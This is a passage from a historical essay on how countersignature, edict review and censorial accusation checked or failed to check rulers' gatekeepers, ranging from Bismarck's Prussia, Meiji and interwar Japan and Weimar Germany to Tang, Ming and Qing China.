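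A minister can't be responsible for a policy he doesn't know about, but he can know about it without controlling every conversation. If ministers had been free to see the emperor alone, on condition that they told Bismarck afterwards what they had agreed, Bismarck could still have objected or resigned, and William could have heard complaints about him. Neither man seems to have wanted this compromise, since Bismarck was defending his position and William wanted to govern in person.

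The letter probably makes the quarrel look more principled than it was, since Bismarck wrote it with publication in mind. Lynn Abrams, a historian of Germany, says that his apparent plan to provoke a constitutional crisis over anti-socialist legislation brought about his fall. Still, the dispute over access was real enough for news of it to reach New Zealand within days. On 25 March, the Waikato Times' *Prince Bismarck* attributed the resignation to the emperor's wish to make ministers responsible independently of the premier.

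Bismarck's refusal to sign did not keep him in office. William accepted his resignation and appointed a general, Leo von Caprivi, and most of the ministers who had agreed with Bismarck stayed on. The emperor still had gatekeepers. Wilhelm von Hahnke and Hermann von Lucanus, the chiefs of his military and civil cabinets, had carried his demands to Bismarck on 17 March. Both kept their daily access to him, and neither answered to parliament.

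### Japan before 1907

Japan's leaders studied Prussia closely when they built their army and constitution. In 1878 they created a general staff whose chief answered to the emperor, not the war minister. The country had just come through the Satsuma Rebellion, led by Saigō Takamori, a hero of the new regime who had held both military and civilian office. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Uniforms during the Boshin War and Meiji era*, the army leader Yamagata Aritomo feared that opposition politicians would restrict the army, or that the government's enemies would stir up its soldiers. The other leaders agreed to separate command from politics because they didn't want another Saigō.

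The army soon applied the separation to paperwork. In November 1886 the government instructed ministers to bring their ordinances to the cabinet before issuing them. On 26 April 1888 the war minister, Ōyama Iwao, notified the cabinet that he would not do so for military matters that the emperor had approved directly. He sent the notice, now in the National Archives of Japan, for the cabinet's information and did not ask for permission.

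The constitution followed in 1889. Article 55 made each minister responsible for his advice to the emperor and required "a Minister of State" to countersign all laws, imperial ordinances and rescripts concerning affairs of state. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 let him set their organisation and peacetime size.

Because Article 55 called for the signature of "a" minister, one was enough. Under rules issued later in 1889, an ordinance that concerned a single ministry needed only the signature of that ministry's head. The National Archives of Japan holds the original of an 1894 ordinance that added military police units for Kanagawa and Nagasaki. It carries the emperor's name and Ōyama's, but the prime minister did not sign it. An army ordinance could therefore satisfy Article 55 without any civilian's approval.

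### The military orders of 1907

Itō Hirobumi, who had led the drafting of the constitution, wanted a stronger prime minister. His advisers prepared a new ordinance on official documents, which from February 1907 required the prime minister to countersign every imperial ordinance, alone or with the minister concerned. It made no exception for the armed forces, so for the first time since 1889 the prime minister could hold up an army ordinance by refusing to sign it.

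The army and navy objected that requiring the prime minister to countersign imperial ordinances would let a civilian interfere with the emperor's command. Yamagata and the war minister, Terauchi Masatake, pressed the case, and Itō gave way. The services left the new ordinance in place, but in September they obtained the emperor's approval for a separate class of document, the military order, for regulations concerning command. A military order that needed publication would carry the emperor's signature and seal and the countersignature of the war or navy minister. It did not need the prime minister's countersignature because it was not an imperial ordinance.

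Only the two service ministers countersigned Military Order No. 1, which created this class of order. In effect, the armed forces granted themselves the exemption through an order that already relied on it.

Itō's reform still had some effect. In 1908 both the prime minister, Saionji Kinmochi, and Terauchi countersigned new regulations for the army's medical departments, as the original in the National Archives of Japan shows. The prime minister therefore gained a say over the medical departments, but he lost his say over matters that the services classed as command. Neither the courts nor the cabinet had the power to decide what counted as command, so in practice the services could usually decide for themselves. In 1937 they used a military order to set up the Imperial General Headquarters, which directed the war in China and did not include the prime minister.

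A minister still countersigned, as Article 55 required, but from 1900 the war and navy ministers had to be generals and admirals on active service, so they depended on their services for their careers. In 1912 Saionji's cabinet refused to pay for two new army divisions. The war minister, Uehara Yūsaku, took his resignation straight to the emperor, the army declined to supply a successor, and the government fell. Japan's army had brought down a cabinet through one minister's resignation, whereas Norway's ministers had resigned together in 1905 to oppose a king.

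### The London treaty

The dispute over command reached a crisis in 1930, when Japan, Britain and the United States negotiated limits on their navies in London. The Japanese naval general staff wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi decided to accept a compromise that gave Japan about 60%, with better terms for other ships. He was also running the navy ministry while the navy minister was in London as a delegate.

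Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff, tried to use his right to report directly to the emperor and asked for an audience at the end of March. The grand chamberlain, Suzuki Kantarō, who managed the emperor's appointments, persuaded him to wait. By the time Katō saw the emperor on 2 April, the government had obtained the emperor's approval and sent its instructions to London. Suzuki was a retired admiral who favoured the treaty. Most historians sympathise with his aim, but he used his position as gatekeeper to decide the argument. A legal right of direct access is a weak check on gatekeepers if a court official can delay the audience by two days.

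The opposition then accused Hamaguchi of infringing the emperor's right of supreme command. This was a stretch, because Article 11 covered command in battle and the size of the fleet fell under Article 12. The cabinet had a recognised role in advising the emperor on fleet size, if only because parliament had to fund it. The constitutional scholar Minobe Tatsukichi made this argument in the government's defence. Hamaguchi also had a large majority in the lower house and the support of the emperor's senior advisers. Japan ratified the treaty in October.

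Hamaguchi won the legal argument, but a nationalist shot him for it at Tokyo station in November, and he died of the wound the next year. Inukai Tsuyoshi, the opposition leader who had accused him, later became prime minister, and naval officers murdered Inukai in May 1932. The politicians who took up the doctrine of independent command had treated it as a way to attack the government, but some officers believed it.

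### Speed, secrecy and unity

People at the time had serious reasons for exempting command from countersignature. An army in the field can't wait for a minister to study every order, and a plan is more likely to leak the more people see it. Soldiers also need to know whom to obey. *The Brain of an Army*, a popular account of the German general staff, includes the argument that it is a great advantage for the head of state to lead in war too, because he knows his staff and troops and they know him. On this view, such armies have "no pronunciamentoes", or military coups.

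Speed is a good reason to exempt orders in battle, but much of what Prussia and Japan exempted, such as appointments, promotions and regulations, could have waited a day for a signature. Even in wartime the delay can be short, because a minister can travel with the army. Paetau notes that in the war of 1866 the people who decided Prussian foreign and military policy were at headquarters or in the king's entourage.

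Secrecy is an even weaker reason for the exemption. A countersignature lets only one more person know the secret, and prime ministers already know diplomatic secrets that are just as dangerous. In 1859, during the war in Italy, William met with three ministers and his top soldiers in the strictest secrecy to settle military and foreign policy, including matters that the law reserved to him alone. Paetau says the meetings led to no consistent decisions, but leaks were not the problem. Secrecy also can't justify exempting Japanese military orders that the government then printed in the official gazette.

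Unity is the most interesting of the three because the exemption often damaged it. In Prussia the war minister, the military cabinet and the general staff all reported separately to the king, an arrangement that Bismarck thought would make a common policy impossible. In Japan the army and the navy had separate staffs, and only the emperor, who rarely imposed a decision, stood above both. Direct command by the emperor came to allow officers to act without him. In September 1931 the commander of the army in Korea sent troops into Manchuria before the emperor had approved it, and the cabinet and the emperor accepted the move afterwards.

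In late October 1918, Germany's naval leadership prepared to send the fleet out for a last battle with the British without telling the chancellor, who was trying to negotiate an armistice. The sailors refused, and their mutiny set off the revolution that ended the monarchy.

Direct command doesn't reliably prevent coups either. Japanese officers attempted several in the 1930s, the largest in February 1936. But German troops also marched on Berlin in 1920, after the constitution had ended the exemption, so requiring a minister's signature was no guarantee against coups. A narrow exemption for wartime operations, with a minister informed promptly, would probably have met most of the honest concerns. It would not have given the king and his military cabinet sole control over officers' careers, which may be why they never accepted it.

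### The gap closed, and a second one

The Weimar constitution of August 1919 replaced the emperor with an elected president. Article 50 required the chancellor or the responsible minister to countersign all the president's orders and decrees, "including those concerning the armed forces". This wording was clearly meant to end the army's exemption from countersignature.

The correction had some effect. In 1926 Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, let a grandson of the exiled emperor take part in military exercises. The civilian defence minister, Otto Gessler, demanded Seeckt's removal, and President Paul von Hindenburg let Seeckt go, although Hindenburg was himself a field marshal and sympathetic to the old army.

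But the president still had considerable power over the people who signed. Deutschlandmuseum's *The Weimar Constitution* lists his powers to appoint and dismiss the chancellor, dissolve the Reichstag and call referendums, and notes that they earned the first president, Friedrich Ebert, the nickname *Ersatzkaiser*, or substitute emperor. The Reichstag was supposed to balance these powers, but only while it was in session could it force a chancellor out by a vote of no confidence or demand the repeal of an emergency decree under Article 48.

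Before Adolf Hitler took office, Hindenburg and his chancellors had already evaded this check by dissolving the Reichstag, the only body that could remove a chancellor the president supported. In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to repeal an emergency decree on the budget. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, with Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's countersignature, and issued a revised version of the decree a few days later. In September 1932 the Reichstag voted against Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 to 42, but Papen had already placed a signed dissolution order on the Speaker's table. The government treated the vote as void, and Papen stayed in office for more than two months.

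Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag again two days later. On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag building. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *On the road to dictatorship*, the government presented Hindenburg with an emergency decree the next day, and he signed it that day. The decree, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (1933), suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", including those protecting personal liberty, the press, assembly and private correspondence. It also let the national government take over the powers of any German state that failed to restore order. Thousands of Communists and Social Democrats were soon under arrest.

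Hindenburg signed the decree, and Hitler, the interior minister Wilhelm Frick and the justice minister Franz Gürtner countersigned it. Article 50 required only one countersignature. Frick was a Nazi, but Gürtner was a conservative who had served in the two previous governments. None of the three had any reason to refuse, because their own government had written the decree. Only the president could still have stopped it by refusing to sign, and he had chosen the chancellor who brought it to him. The Reichstag could not demand repeal because no Reichstag was sitting.

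Countersignature failed in two ways. In Prussia and Japan, the rule did not cover a class of military orders, or covered them only through a minister who was himself a soldier. In Weimar Germany, the rule covered every order, but the signer was dependent on the president, who could choose a chancellor willing to sign and, with him, dissolve the assembly that could have removed the chancellor. An effective check needs both a rule that covers the orders in question and an independent signer, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. The second failure had already occurred in France in 1830, under a charter that did not exempt the army.

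Under West Germany's 1949 constitution, the president's orders still need a countersignature, but parliament elects the chancellor and can remove one only by electing another. The president can dissolve parliament only in narrow circumstances. When the country rearmed in 1956, it gave command of the forces to the defence minister in peacetime and the chancellor in war. Both must answer to parliament for how they use it.

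## Returning edicts and accusing favourites: Tang and Ming China

In Weimar Germany, a second person had to sign every presidential order, and the president got round the rule by choosing the signer. Chinese emperors had made their own edicts depend on a second office almost thirteen centuries earlier. China had no parliament, so the officials who checked an order answered only to the ruler who had given it.

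### Draft, review, carry out

Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), an edict normally went through three departments. The Secretariat drafted it. The Chancellery reviewed the draft, and officials there called supervising secretaries could correct the text or send it back. The Department of State Affairs then carried out the approved edict through six ministries.

This arrangement grew partly out of a worry about gatekeepers. Zhang Guogang's *From Three Dukes and Nine Ministers to Three Departments and Six Ministries* (2026) traces how emperors from the second century BC on moved decisions from their chief ministers to secretaries inside the palace. In the third century AD an official named Jiang Ji warned the emperor of Wei, one of the states into which China had split, that the secretaries were becoming dangerous too. Even a scrupulous secretary, he argued, was at the ruler's side every day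 and might settle matters while the ruler was tired. Once other officials saw that the secretary could sway decisions, they would court him, and flatterers would reach the ruler while honest people could not.

The emperor did not take the advice, but later rulers had a separate group of attendants check the secretaries' drafts. The founder of the Sui dynasty, who took the throne in 581, joined drafting, review and execution into one system. He had been chief minister of the dynasty he overthrew, so he knew that a minister could seize the throne. Zhang concludes that the system was meant to stop ministers from usurping the emperor's power.

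In 627 the Tang emperor Taizong told Wang Gui, a deputy head of the Chancellery, that the two departments existed to check each other and that the Chancellery must correct faulty edicts. He complained that officials let errors pass to spare a colleague's feelings or avoid a grudge, and said such politeness had helped to ruin the Sui. In the winter of 626–627 he had approved an order to conscript youths under eighteen if they were big enough, and the official Wei Zheng refused several times to sign it. Taizong lost his temper, but dropped the plan after hearing Wei Zheng's reasons.

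Review could also block a favourite's appointment. Many officials blamed Lu Qi, a former chief minister, for the mutiny that drove Emperor Dezong from his capital in 783. Dezong exiled him under pressure but still liked him, and in 785 decided to make him a prefect. The supervising secretary Yuan Gao refused to draft the edict. The chief ministers had someone else write it, but when it was issued Yuan Gao held it back and sent in a protest. Other officials joined him, and Dezong gave Lu Qi a minor post instead.

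Like countersignature, Tang review made an order's validity depend on a second office. But a Belgian minister answers to the House, and Norway's ministers had the Storting's support in 1905. Tang reviewers answered only to the emperor, who appointed, promoted, dismissed and punished them. Yuan Gao could make Dezong reconsider, but if Dezong had insisted, he could have found a more obliging reviewer, and no assembly would have held him to account.

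Joint meetings weakened the system further. After Taizong's successor, Gaozong, the heads of the departments increasingly settled important business in a joint council. This must have saved a lot of time, but the Chancellery's chiefs had now already agreed to an edict when it arrived there for review, so the reviewers were checking their own superiors' decisions. Zhang notes that the council met in the Chancellery until about 683, when Pei Yan, who led its business, became head of the Secretariat and moved the meetings there.

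### An edict that skipped its reviewers

In 687 the chief minister Liu Yizhi tried to use the rule to defend himself. He owed much of his career to Empress Wu, Gaozong's widow, who governed in place of her son, Emperor Ruizong. Liu had been one of the scholars she consulted inside the palace to bypass the chief ministers, and in 684 he had helped her depose Ruizong's elder brother. But he later told a subordinate in private that she ought to hand power back to Ruizong. The subordinate reported him to Wu, who had set up a box for petitions and denunciations in 686.

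Accusers charged Liu with taking bribes from a Khitan chieftain and having an affair with a dead colleague's concubine. Wu sent a prefect to investigate. When the prefect read out her order, Liu asked how anyone could call it an edict if it had not passed through the Secretariat and the Chancellery. Zhang cites the remark as a statement of the basic procedure for imperial orders, but Wu treated it as resistance to her envoy. Ruizong wrote to her on Liu's behalf. Liu's friends congratulated him, but he told them that a plea from the emperor would only hasten his death. Wu ordered him to kill himself, and later exiled two officials who had praised the farewell letter he wrote to her.

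Liu was probably right about the procedure. But China had no court that could declare the order void, as the commercial court in Paris did with one of the July Ordinances in 1830. None of the officials responsible for carrying out the order refused. Liu had also helped Wu govern without the regular offices when it suited him, which weakened his complaint.

Later rulers mostly evaded review by quieter means. According to Chang Fu-hwa (2007), the power to return edicts fell into disuse around the end of the Tang, and the Song dynasty revived it in 993. The Song court then found ways around it, and several times the practice stopped altogether. Reviewers were also nervous about objecting, because an edict represented the ruler's personal will. They hoped that the drafters would refuse a bad order before it reached them, and if that failed, they left it to the censors to criticise it afterwards.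 The presence of two other groups who could object seems to have given the reviewers an excuse not to do so themselves.

### Young men with little to lose

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) relied more heavily on accusation. Hucker (1978), in *The Ming Dynasty*, describes how its founder, Zhu Yuanzhang, executed his senior chief minister in 1380 on a charge of plotting to overthrow him. Zhu then abolished the post, made it a capital offence to propose bringing it back, and broke up the censorate along with the other top agencies. When he rebuilt the censorate in 1382 and 1383, he kept its power divided. Superiors managed the investigating censors as staff, but each censor answered directly to the throne for his surveillance of other officials, so a gatekeeper could not silence them all by winning over their superiors.

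The supervising secretaries worked alongside them. They had kept their Tang title but now belonged to six independent offices, one for each ministry. They checked edicts on their way out of the palace and could seal up a faulty one and return it. *On the Appointment of Supervising Secretaries in the Ming* (1987) explains that they could speak on any question of policy, not just their own ministry's business, and that contemporaries grouped them with the censors as "speaking officials". There were about 170 speaking officials in the 1620s.

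In *Heard on the Wind*, Guy (2021) summarises Hucker's account of what set Chinese censors apart. They had great prestige and autonomy. They wrote straight to the emperor, without going through their superiors, and could choose their own subjects and evidence. They were fairly young and of low rank, because people feared that a senior official would come to value his position more than his principles. They moved between the censorate and other posts rather than specialising. Guy adds that censors were vulnerable because no rule protected them from the sort of accusations they made against others.

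These choices were sensible, but each had a drawback. A junior official has less to lose than a minister, but he has his career ahead of him and in a few years may be working under a friend of the man he accused. The freedom to choose evidence helped censors expose people who concealed their wrongdoing, but it also made weak accusations easier to make. Walker (1947), in *The Control System of the Chinese Government*, notes that from Tang times censors opened their petitions by saying, in a stock phrase, that they had heard a rumour and looked into it.

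The system seems to have worked fairly well against ordinary officials. Hucker credits the censors' powers with making Ming government largely self-correcting. Criticising the emperor was much more dangerous. Zhu Yuanzhang had 85 passages cut from the works of the philosopher Mencius, including those that urged ministers to criticise a ruler's errors. In 1519, the Zhengde emperor had 146 officials flogged for protesting against one of his wasteful military outings, and 11 of them died.

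The founder's reforms had also left the government without a chief minister, so nobody could lawfully take decisions when an emperor lost interest in them. Senior advisers called grand secretaries drafted replies to memorials, the written reports and requests that officials sent to the throne. Palace eunuchs, castrated men who served the imperial household, then handled the emperor's copies and his approval, and a lazy emperor could leave almost everything to them.

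### Twenty-four charges

The Tianqi emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at the age of fourteen, preferred carpentry to paperwork. He trusted Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch in his fifties, and Wei's ally Madame Ke, who had been the emperor's nurse. Wei's influence over the replies to memorials let him issue orders in the emperor's name. By early 1624 he also ran the Eastern Depot, a secret police agency that could arrest and torture people without going through the courts.

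Wei's main opponents belonged to the Donglin movement, named after an academy near Shanghai that taught a strict, militant Confucianism. Dardess (2002) explains in *Blood and History in China* that its leaders wanted to give the government a new moral direction and worked to get their sympathisers into key offices. One of them, Yang Lian, was a deputy head of the censorate. In 1620, as a supervising secretary, he had helped get the young emperor away from one of his late father's consorts, who was trying to keep control of him.

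On 15 July 1624 Yang submitted a memorial accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes. Some concerned events inside the palace, such as the death of a concubine and the loss of the empress's unborn child, which an outsider could hardly prove. Others were easier to check, including those that clearly described Wei as a gatekeeper. Yang wrote that Wei had taken over the drafting of imperial replies, and that when Wei left the capital, messengers rode after him by night with government business and no decision came out until he returned. Yang asked the emperor to put Wei on trial and send Madame Ke out of the palace.

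The account of what happened next comes from the official history of the Ming, which is hostile to Wei. Yang had planned to present the memorial to the emperor at the morning audience. When the palace cancelled the next day's audience, Yang feared a leak, so he sent the memorial in by the ordinary route, which gave Wei time to prepare. Wei went to the emperor in tears and offered to give up the Eastern Depot, and Madame Ke spoke up for him. The emperor told another eunuch, Wang Tiqian, to read the accusation aloud, but Wang was also on Wei's side and left out the most damaging parts. The emperor kindly asked Wei to stay and reprimanded Yang the next day.

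More than seventy officials then sent in accusations of their own. Yang decided to repeat his charges in person at an audience, but Wei found out and kept the emperor from holding one for three days. When the emperor appeared, several hundred eunuchs with armour under their robes lined the steps. An order forbade the officials on Yang's side of the hall to speak, and Yang gave up.

Yang's right to address the throne directly, like Katō's right to report to the Japanese emperor in 1930, was of little use while his opponents controlled access to the throne. The supervising secretaries could return a bad edict, but this achieved little because it went back to the palace and to the people who had sent it.

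### The accusers become the accused

Wei answered with violence within weeks. Wan Jing, an official in the Ministry of Works who had also accused him, died that summer after a flogging. Grand Secretary Ye Xianggao had sought a compromise that would let Wei retire with honour, and resigned when it failed. By the end of the year Yang and most of the other Donglin leaders had lost their posts.

Wei found many of his helpers among people the Donglin had attacked. The most useful was Cui Chengxiu, an investigating censor. In the autumn of 1624 Gao Panlong, a Donglin leader and the new head of the censorate, accused Cui of corruption, and the minister of personnel recommended banishing him to the frontier. Cui went to Wei at night, begged for protection and became his adopted son. He then gave Wei lists of Donglin members to purge. By the autumn of 1627 Cui was both minister of war and head of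 the censorate.

In 1625 Wei's allies needed a crime to charge Yang with. One of them pointed out that a bribery charge, especially one involving the loss of territory, would work better than attacking him for his part in the palace quarrel of 1620. They therefore claimed that Yang and others had taken money from Xiong Tingbi, a commander whom the court blamed for defeats in the north-east. The secret police tortured a go-between named Wang Wenyan to get him to confirm it. He refused, and after he died they produced a confession in his name.

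The police brought Yang and five others to a prison in Beijing, where jailers tortured them on the pretext of recovering the bribes. Yang, the censor Zuo Guangdou and the supervising secretary Wei Dazhong, who was no relation of the eunuch, died there in late August 1625. The other three were dead by the end of autumn. Five of the six were serving or former speaking officials. Dardess notes that a man who worked under cover as a prison orderly left a detailed account of their treatment, and much of what historians know about their last weeks comes from it. More arrests and deaths followed in 1626. Hucker puts the number of officials on the blacklists at more than 700.

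The censorate kept accusing people during these years. Wei's allies filled the vacant posts, and censors who wanted promotion attacked Donglin members or praised Wei.

The Tianqi emperor died in September 1627 without a surviving son, and his sixteen-year-old brother, the Chongzhen emperor, succeeded him. He waited a few weeks before acting. The first serious attack on Cui came from Yang Weiyuan, a censor who had been on Wei's side and presumably wanted to distance himself from Wei before Wei fell. A student named Qian Jiazheng then submitted a list of ten crimes by Wei. The emperor summoned Wei and had a eunuch read the list aloud to him. In December he banished Wei from the capital and then ordered his arrest, and Wei hanged himself on the road. Cui also killed himself.

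### The emperor or the factions?

The simplest explanation for the failure of 1624 is that the emperor would not act, and the events of 1627 strongly support it. Qian was a student with no office, and his charges overlapped with Yang's, yet he succeeded where the deputy head of the censorate and seventy colleagues had failed. The main difference was the new emperor, Chongzhen, who had no affection for Wei and good reason to fear him.

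Other historians put more of the blame on the accusers. Guy writes that accusations and counter-accusations paralysed the late Ming court and contributed to the fall of the dynasty. Such accusations had become more common under the Wanli emperor, who reigned until 1620 and left many memorials unanswered. If nobody investigates a charge, nobody clears the innocent or punishes the liar, and an official who wants attention has to make a more extreme charge next time.

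Dardess criticises the Donglin radicals in particular. The dynasty was losing territory to the Jurchens, later called the Manchus, and Donglin moderates wanted everyone to set quarrels aside and deal with the war. The radicals insisted on moral renewal first. They turned matters that looked trivial, above all three disputed incidents in the imperial family, into life-and-death struggles. They treated anyone who wanted to negotiate as corrupt, and Dardess argues that they left their opponents little choice but to crush them. Ye Xianggao had noticed in 1624 that the radicals misjudged how their claims to absolute righteousness would sound to the people in power. Wei's side also had some success in government, winning the first Ming victory over the Jurchens in 1626.

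This explains why so many educated officials were willing to work for a eunuch most of them probably despised. Cui had nowhere else to go, and others whom the Donglin had driven out of office wanted revenge. It may also explain why a memorial with twenty-four charges, some of them little more than palace gossip, was easy to dismiss as one more attack by a faction. A short accusation limited to Wei's control of documents would have been harder to dismiss, since the emperor could have tested it by asking the grand secretaries.

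But faction does not explain the emperor's decision very well. He heard an edited version of Yang's evidence from one of Wei's friends, while two people he had been close to since childhood pleaded with him. Nothing suggests that he weighed the evidence and found it partisan.

Accusations against favourites had also failed long before the Donglin academy reopened in 1604. In 1506 senior officials tried to have the eunuch Liu Jin removed, but he drove them from office. In 1553 Yang Jisheng, an official in the Ministry of War, accused the powerful grand secretary Yan Song of a long list of crimes and was executed two years later. The emperor's trust in Wei therefore better explains why the accusation failed. The factional quarrels had more effect on how many people died afterwards.

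### When the ruler trusts the accused

Liu Jin and Yan Song both eventually fell. In 1510 another eunuch, Zhang Yong, returned from putting down a rebellion and gave the emperor a list of charges against Liu at a banquet. The emperor had Liu arrested that night. In 1562 a censor brought down Yan Song by accusing his son, but only after a Daoist medium whom the emperor trusted had turned the emperor against the family. In both cases, somebody with private access to the emperor turned him against the favourite after public accusations had failed. An accusation could bring down a favourite whom the ruler had begun to doubt, but it usually took another favourite, who might be no better, to create that doubt.

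Walker reports the scholar Wu Chih-fang's objection that the censorate got its power from the emperor, represented his interests and could not force him to take its advice. Walker calls these points rather legalistic and thinks they ignore the spirit of the institution. Dozens of officials showed that spirit when they followed Yang Lian at obvious risk to themselves. Still, Wu was right that the censorate could not force the emperor to act, and that was what mattered in 1624. Nobody had to act on Yang's accusation, and Wei learned from it who his enemies were.

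Yang's memorial had some effect outside the palace. The Beijing Gazette circulated extracts from memorials, so people far from court could learn what officials were saying. Dardess describes crowds of tradesmen and other commoners who wept, made offerings and gave money as the police took Yang north in 1625. When officers came to Suzhou the next year to arrest another Donglin official, Zhou Shunchang, shopkeepers and labourers rioted. The accusations also left a written case against Wei that the next emperor and his officials could use. But they could use it only because the Tianqi emperor died at twenty-one, and by then it was too late for the people Wei had killed. If the emperor had lived as long as his grandfather Wanli, Wei would probably have died in office.

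Dardess points out that the prisoners could have joined the crowds supporting them in their home cities and resisted. They gave themselves up instead, because none of them questioned the emperor's right to make the final decision, even when they knew who was making it for him.

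## Censors and secret reports under the Qing

The Manchu Qing dynasty ruled China from 1644 to 1912. Its early emperors believed quarrelling censors had helped bring down the Ming, so they kept the censorate but controlled it more tightly. They also developed palace memorials, secret reports that chosen officials sent straight to the emperor. These let the emperor learn about a gatekeeper without waiting for a censor to make an open accusation.

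### From sealed memorial to penalty

The Qing had 44 investigating censors, who could accuse any official in the empire. Guy's book *Three Impeachments* (2024) describes how a censorial impeachment worked:

1. The censor sent the emperor a sealed memorial that stated the facts and asked for an order. The law forbade him to investigate the case himself.
2. The emperor decided how serious the charge was. He could ask officials simply to examine it and advise him, to recommend a penalty, or to recommend a severe one.
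3. If he wanted an investigation, he chose the investigators, often three of them in a serious case. They reported only on the facts.
4. If the report convinced him, he sent the case to the Ministry of Punishments for a criminal penalty, or to the Ministry of Personnel for a fine, demotion or dismissal.
5. The ministry recommended a penalty and the emperor made the final decision, often reducing it as a mark of his grace.

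Separating the accuser from the investigators gave the accused some protection against a vindictive censor, but it put honest censors at risk. According to Guy, ministers told the Kangxi emperor (r. 1661–1722) in 1679 that, under the law, a censor could report a rumour without penalty if it proved true but could himself be impeached if it proved false. His career therefore depended on an inquiry he could not take part in, run by people he had not chosen. If the accused had enough influence at court to affect the choice of investigators, the censor had good reason to keep quiet.

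### The astronomer's complaint

By 1687 the most influential official at court was Mingzhu, a Manchu aristocrat who had served as minister of war and then spent about ten years as a grand secretary. Kangxi gave his orders aloud at the morning audience, and the grand secretaries wrote them up as edicts. Mingzhu dominated the other grand secretaries and spoke up more than anyone else when the emperor asked whom to appoint.

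That summer there was a drought in the north-east. Kangxi feared that his government had offended heaven and asked officials to tell him what was wrong with it. Most assured him that nothing was wrong. Dong Han, an unranked observer at the imperial observatory, sent in a list of criticisms. He urged the emperor to listen to more people and to open the channels through which junior officials could comment on policy. Kangxi told the grand secretaries that the channels did seem to be blocked, and asked them to discuss the memorial.

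Mingzhu replied the same afternoon. He said that Kangxi met his ministers every day and encouraged them to speak, that nothing obstructed communication between them, and that nobody had ever suffered for submitting a memorial. He concluded that the channels had never been closed, and added that Dong was an official of extremely low rank. Guy points out that Kangxi may well have listened to the courtiers he met daily, but that Dong was worried about everyone else. Kangxi had asked the people who had most to lose from a different answer. Guy also writes that someone at court tried to suppress Dong's memorial, and that an official named Tang Bin prevented it.

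Mingzhu also cited a recent order excusing censors from attending audiences as evidence that the emperor was open to criticism. But by Mingzhu's own account, Kangxi gave the order because he suspected that the censors there were afraid to speak. That reason supported Dong's complaint more than Mingzhu's answer.

In late autumn 1687, on his first day back in Beijing after the annual hunt, Kangxi announced that censors could again base accusations on hearsay. He explained that they had been afraid to report bribery because they had not seen the money change hands, and no one who had taken a bribe would admit it. He blamed the ban on the regents who had governed during his childhood. Guy found no such order from the regents, but he did find a forceful edict of 1679 in which Kangxi himself attacked censors for relying on hearsay. At that time Kangxi had just dismissed Mingzhu's predecessor and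 wanted the accusations against the man's followers to stop. By 1687 he wanted censors to make accusations again. The law hardly changed, since a censor whose charge proved false still risked impeachment, but censors now knew that the emperor would welcome charges.

Mingzhu, who had to publish the edict, protested that hearsay accusations had existed only in the late Ming, when worthless people had used them to attack each other and take revenge. Kangxi answered "Noted". Mingzhu was wrong about the history, because censors had used hearsay for more than a thousand years, but the Donglin period had shown that the danger was real.

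### Guo Xiu's charges

A censor named Chen Zizhi tested the new policy within weeks. He accused Zhang Qian, governor of the central province of Huguang, of extorting money from salt merchants, the provincial mint and the wharves on the Yangzi. Chen thought whoever had recommended Zhang must have taken bribes. Kangxi praised Chen, promised him promotion and ordered ministers to punish the people who had recommended Zhang.

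Guo Xiu had joined the censorate earlier in 1687, after seven years as a district magistrate. Tang Bin had recommended him, describing him as blunt and argumentative. When a general's agent came to Guo's district to demand a kickback and tied up one of his clerks, Guo had hit the agent on the jaw and knocked him into a canal. On 24 February 1688 he accused Jin Fu, who directed the works on the Yellow River, of spending millions without making the river any safer. Kangxi asked whether the memorial named anyone at court who was interfering in river business, and Guo said it did not. About ten days later he submitted another memorial, against Mingzhu.

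Guy sorts its eight charges into four kinds. The first was that Mingzhu had altered the emperor's orders while drafting them. In the Zhang Qian case, the written order left out the punishment of those who had recommended Zhang. Under Qing law, officials answered for the conduct of anyone they recommended, so the omission protected Zhang's sponsors at court. This abuse was subtler than misusing Henry VIII's stamp, because the order was genuine apart from the missing part.

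Guo also accused Mingzhu of leading a faction that sold offices. After an audience, Mingzhu told officials waiting by the palace gate what the emperor was thinking. He took credit for popular orders, but if an order was unpopular, he said that the emperor had been displeased and that he had gently talked him round. Candidates for provincial posts paid Mingzhu's associate Yu Guozhu, then recovered the money from the people they governed. Mingzhu and Jin Fu also allegedly shared money meant for river repairs.

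The remaining charge concerned the censorate, which Mingzhu's follower Foron had headed for a time. According to Guo Xiu, Mingzhu and Yu took bribes for assigning censors to investigations, arranged who became a censor, and required censors to show Mingzhu their memorials before submitting them. If so, Mingzhu controlled the body that was supposed to report him and would have read most accusations against him before the emperor did.

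Guo was too junior to have seen any of the bribery, so he relied on the new permission to use hearsay. Guy thinks one of Guo's sources may have been Yu Chenglong, an official who had quarrelled with Jin Fu over the river. Yu had reportedly told Kangxi privately about Mingzhu's corruption. According to the same story, Kangxi asked his calligraphy tutor, Gao Shiqi, whether it was true and why nobody had submitted a memorial. Gao replied, "Who doesn't fear death?"

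Nobody can now verify the charges about the censorate, though Guy finds plenty of evidence consistent with them. The charge about the altered order was stronger because Kangxi knew what he had said about Zhang's sponsors and could compare it with the written text. Yang Lian's 1624 memorial against Wei Zhongxian would have benefited from more charges that the emperor could check himself.

The courtier Li Guangdi later claimed that Kangxi had written the charges himself and passed them to Guo through Gao Shiqi. This is unlikely, since Guo went on to accuse Gao too. Guy argues that an emperor who was already certain could have dismissed Mingzhu without them. Kangxi may have wanted confirmation from an outsider, or a written record before he moved against a man with so many followers. Even so, he had invited hearsay, rewarded Chen for using it, and practically asked Guo for names.

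### A dismissal without an investigation

Kangxi never ordered an investigation of Mingzhu or allowed discussion of the case at court. He answered with a long edict, which Guy describes as a lesson to all officials. In it he complained about officials who formed cliques or sat silently through meetings and blamed others afterwards, but only hinted at what Mingzhu had done. He then dismissed four of the five grand secretaries, more than Guo had asked for, and sent Mingzhu to serve in the imperial bodyguard.

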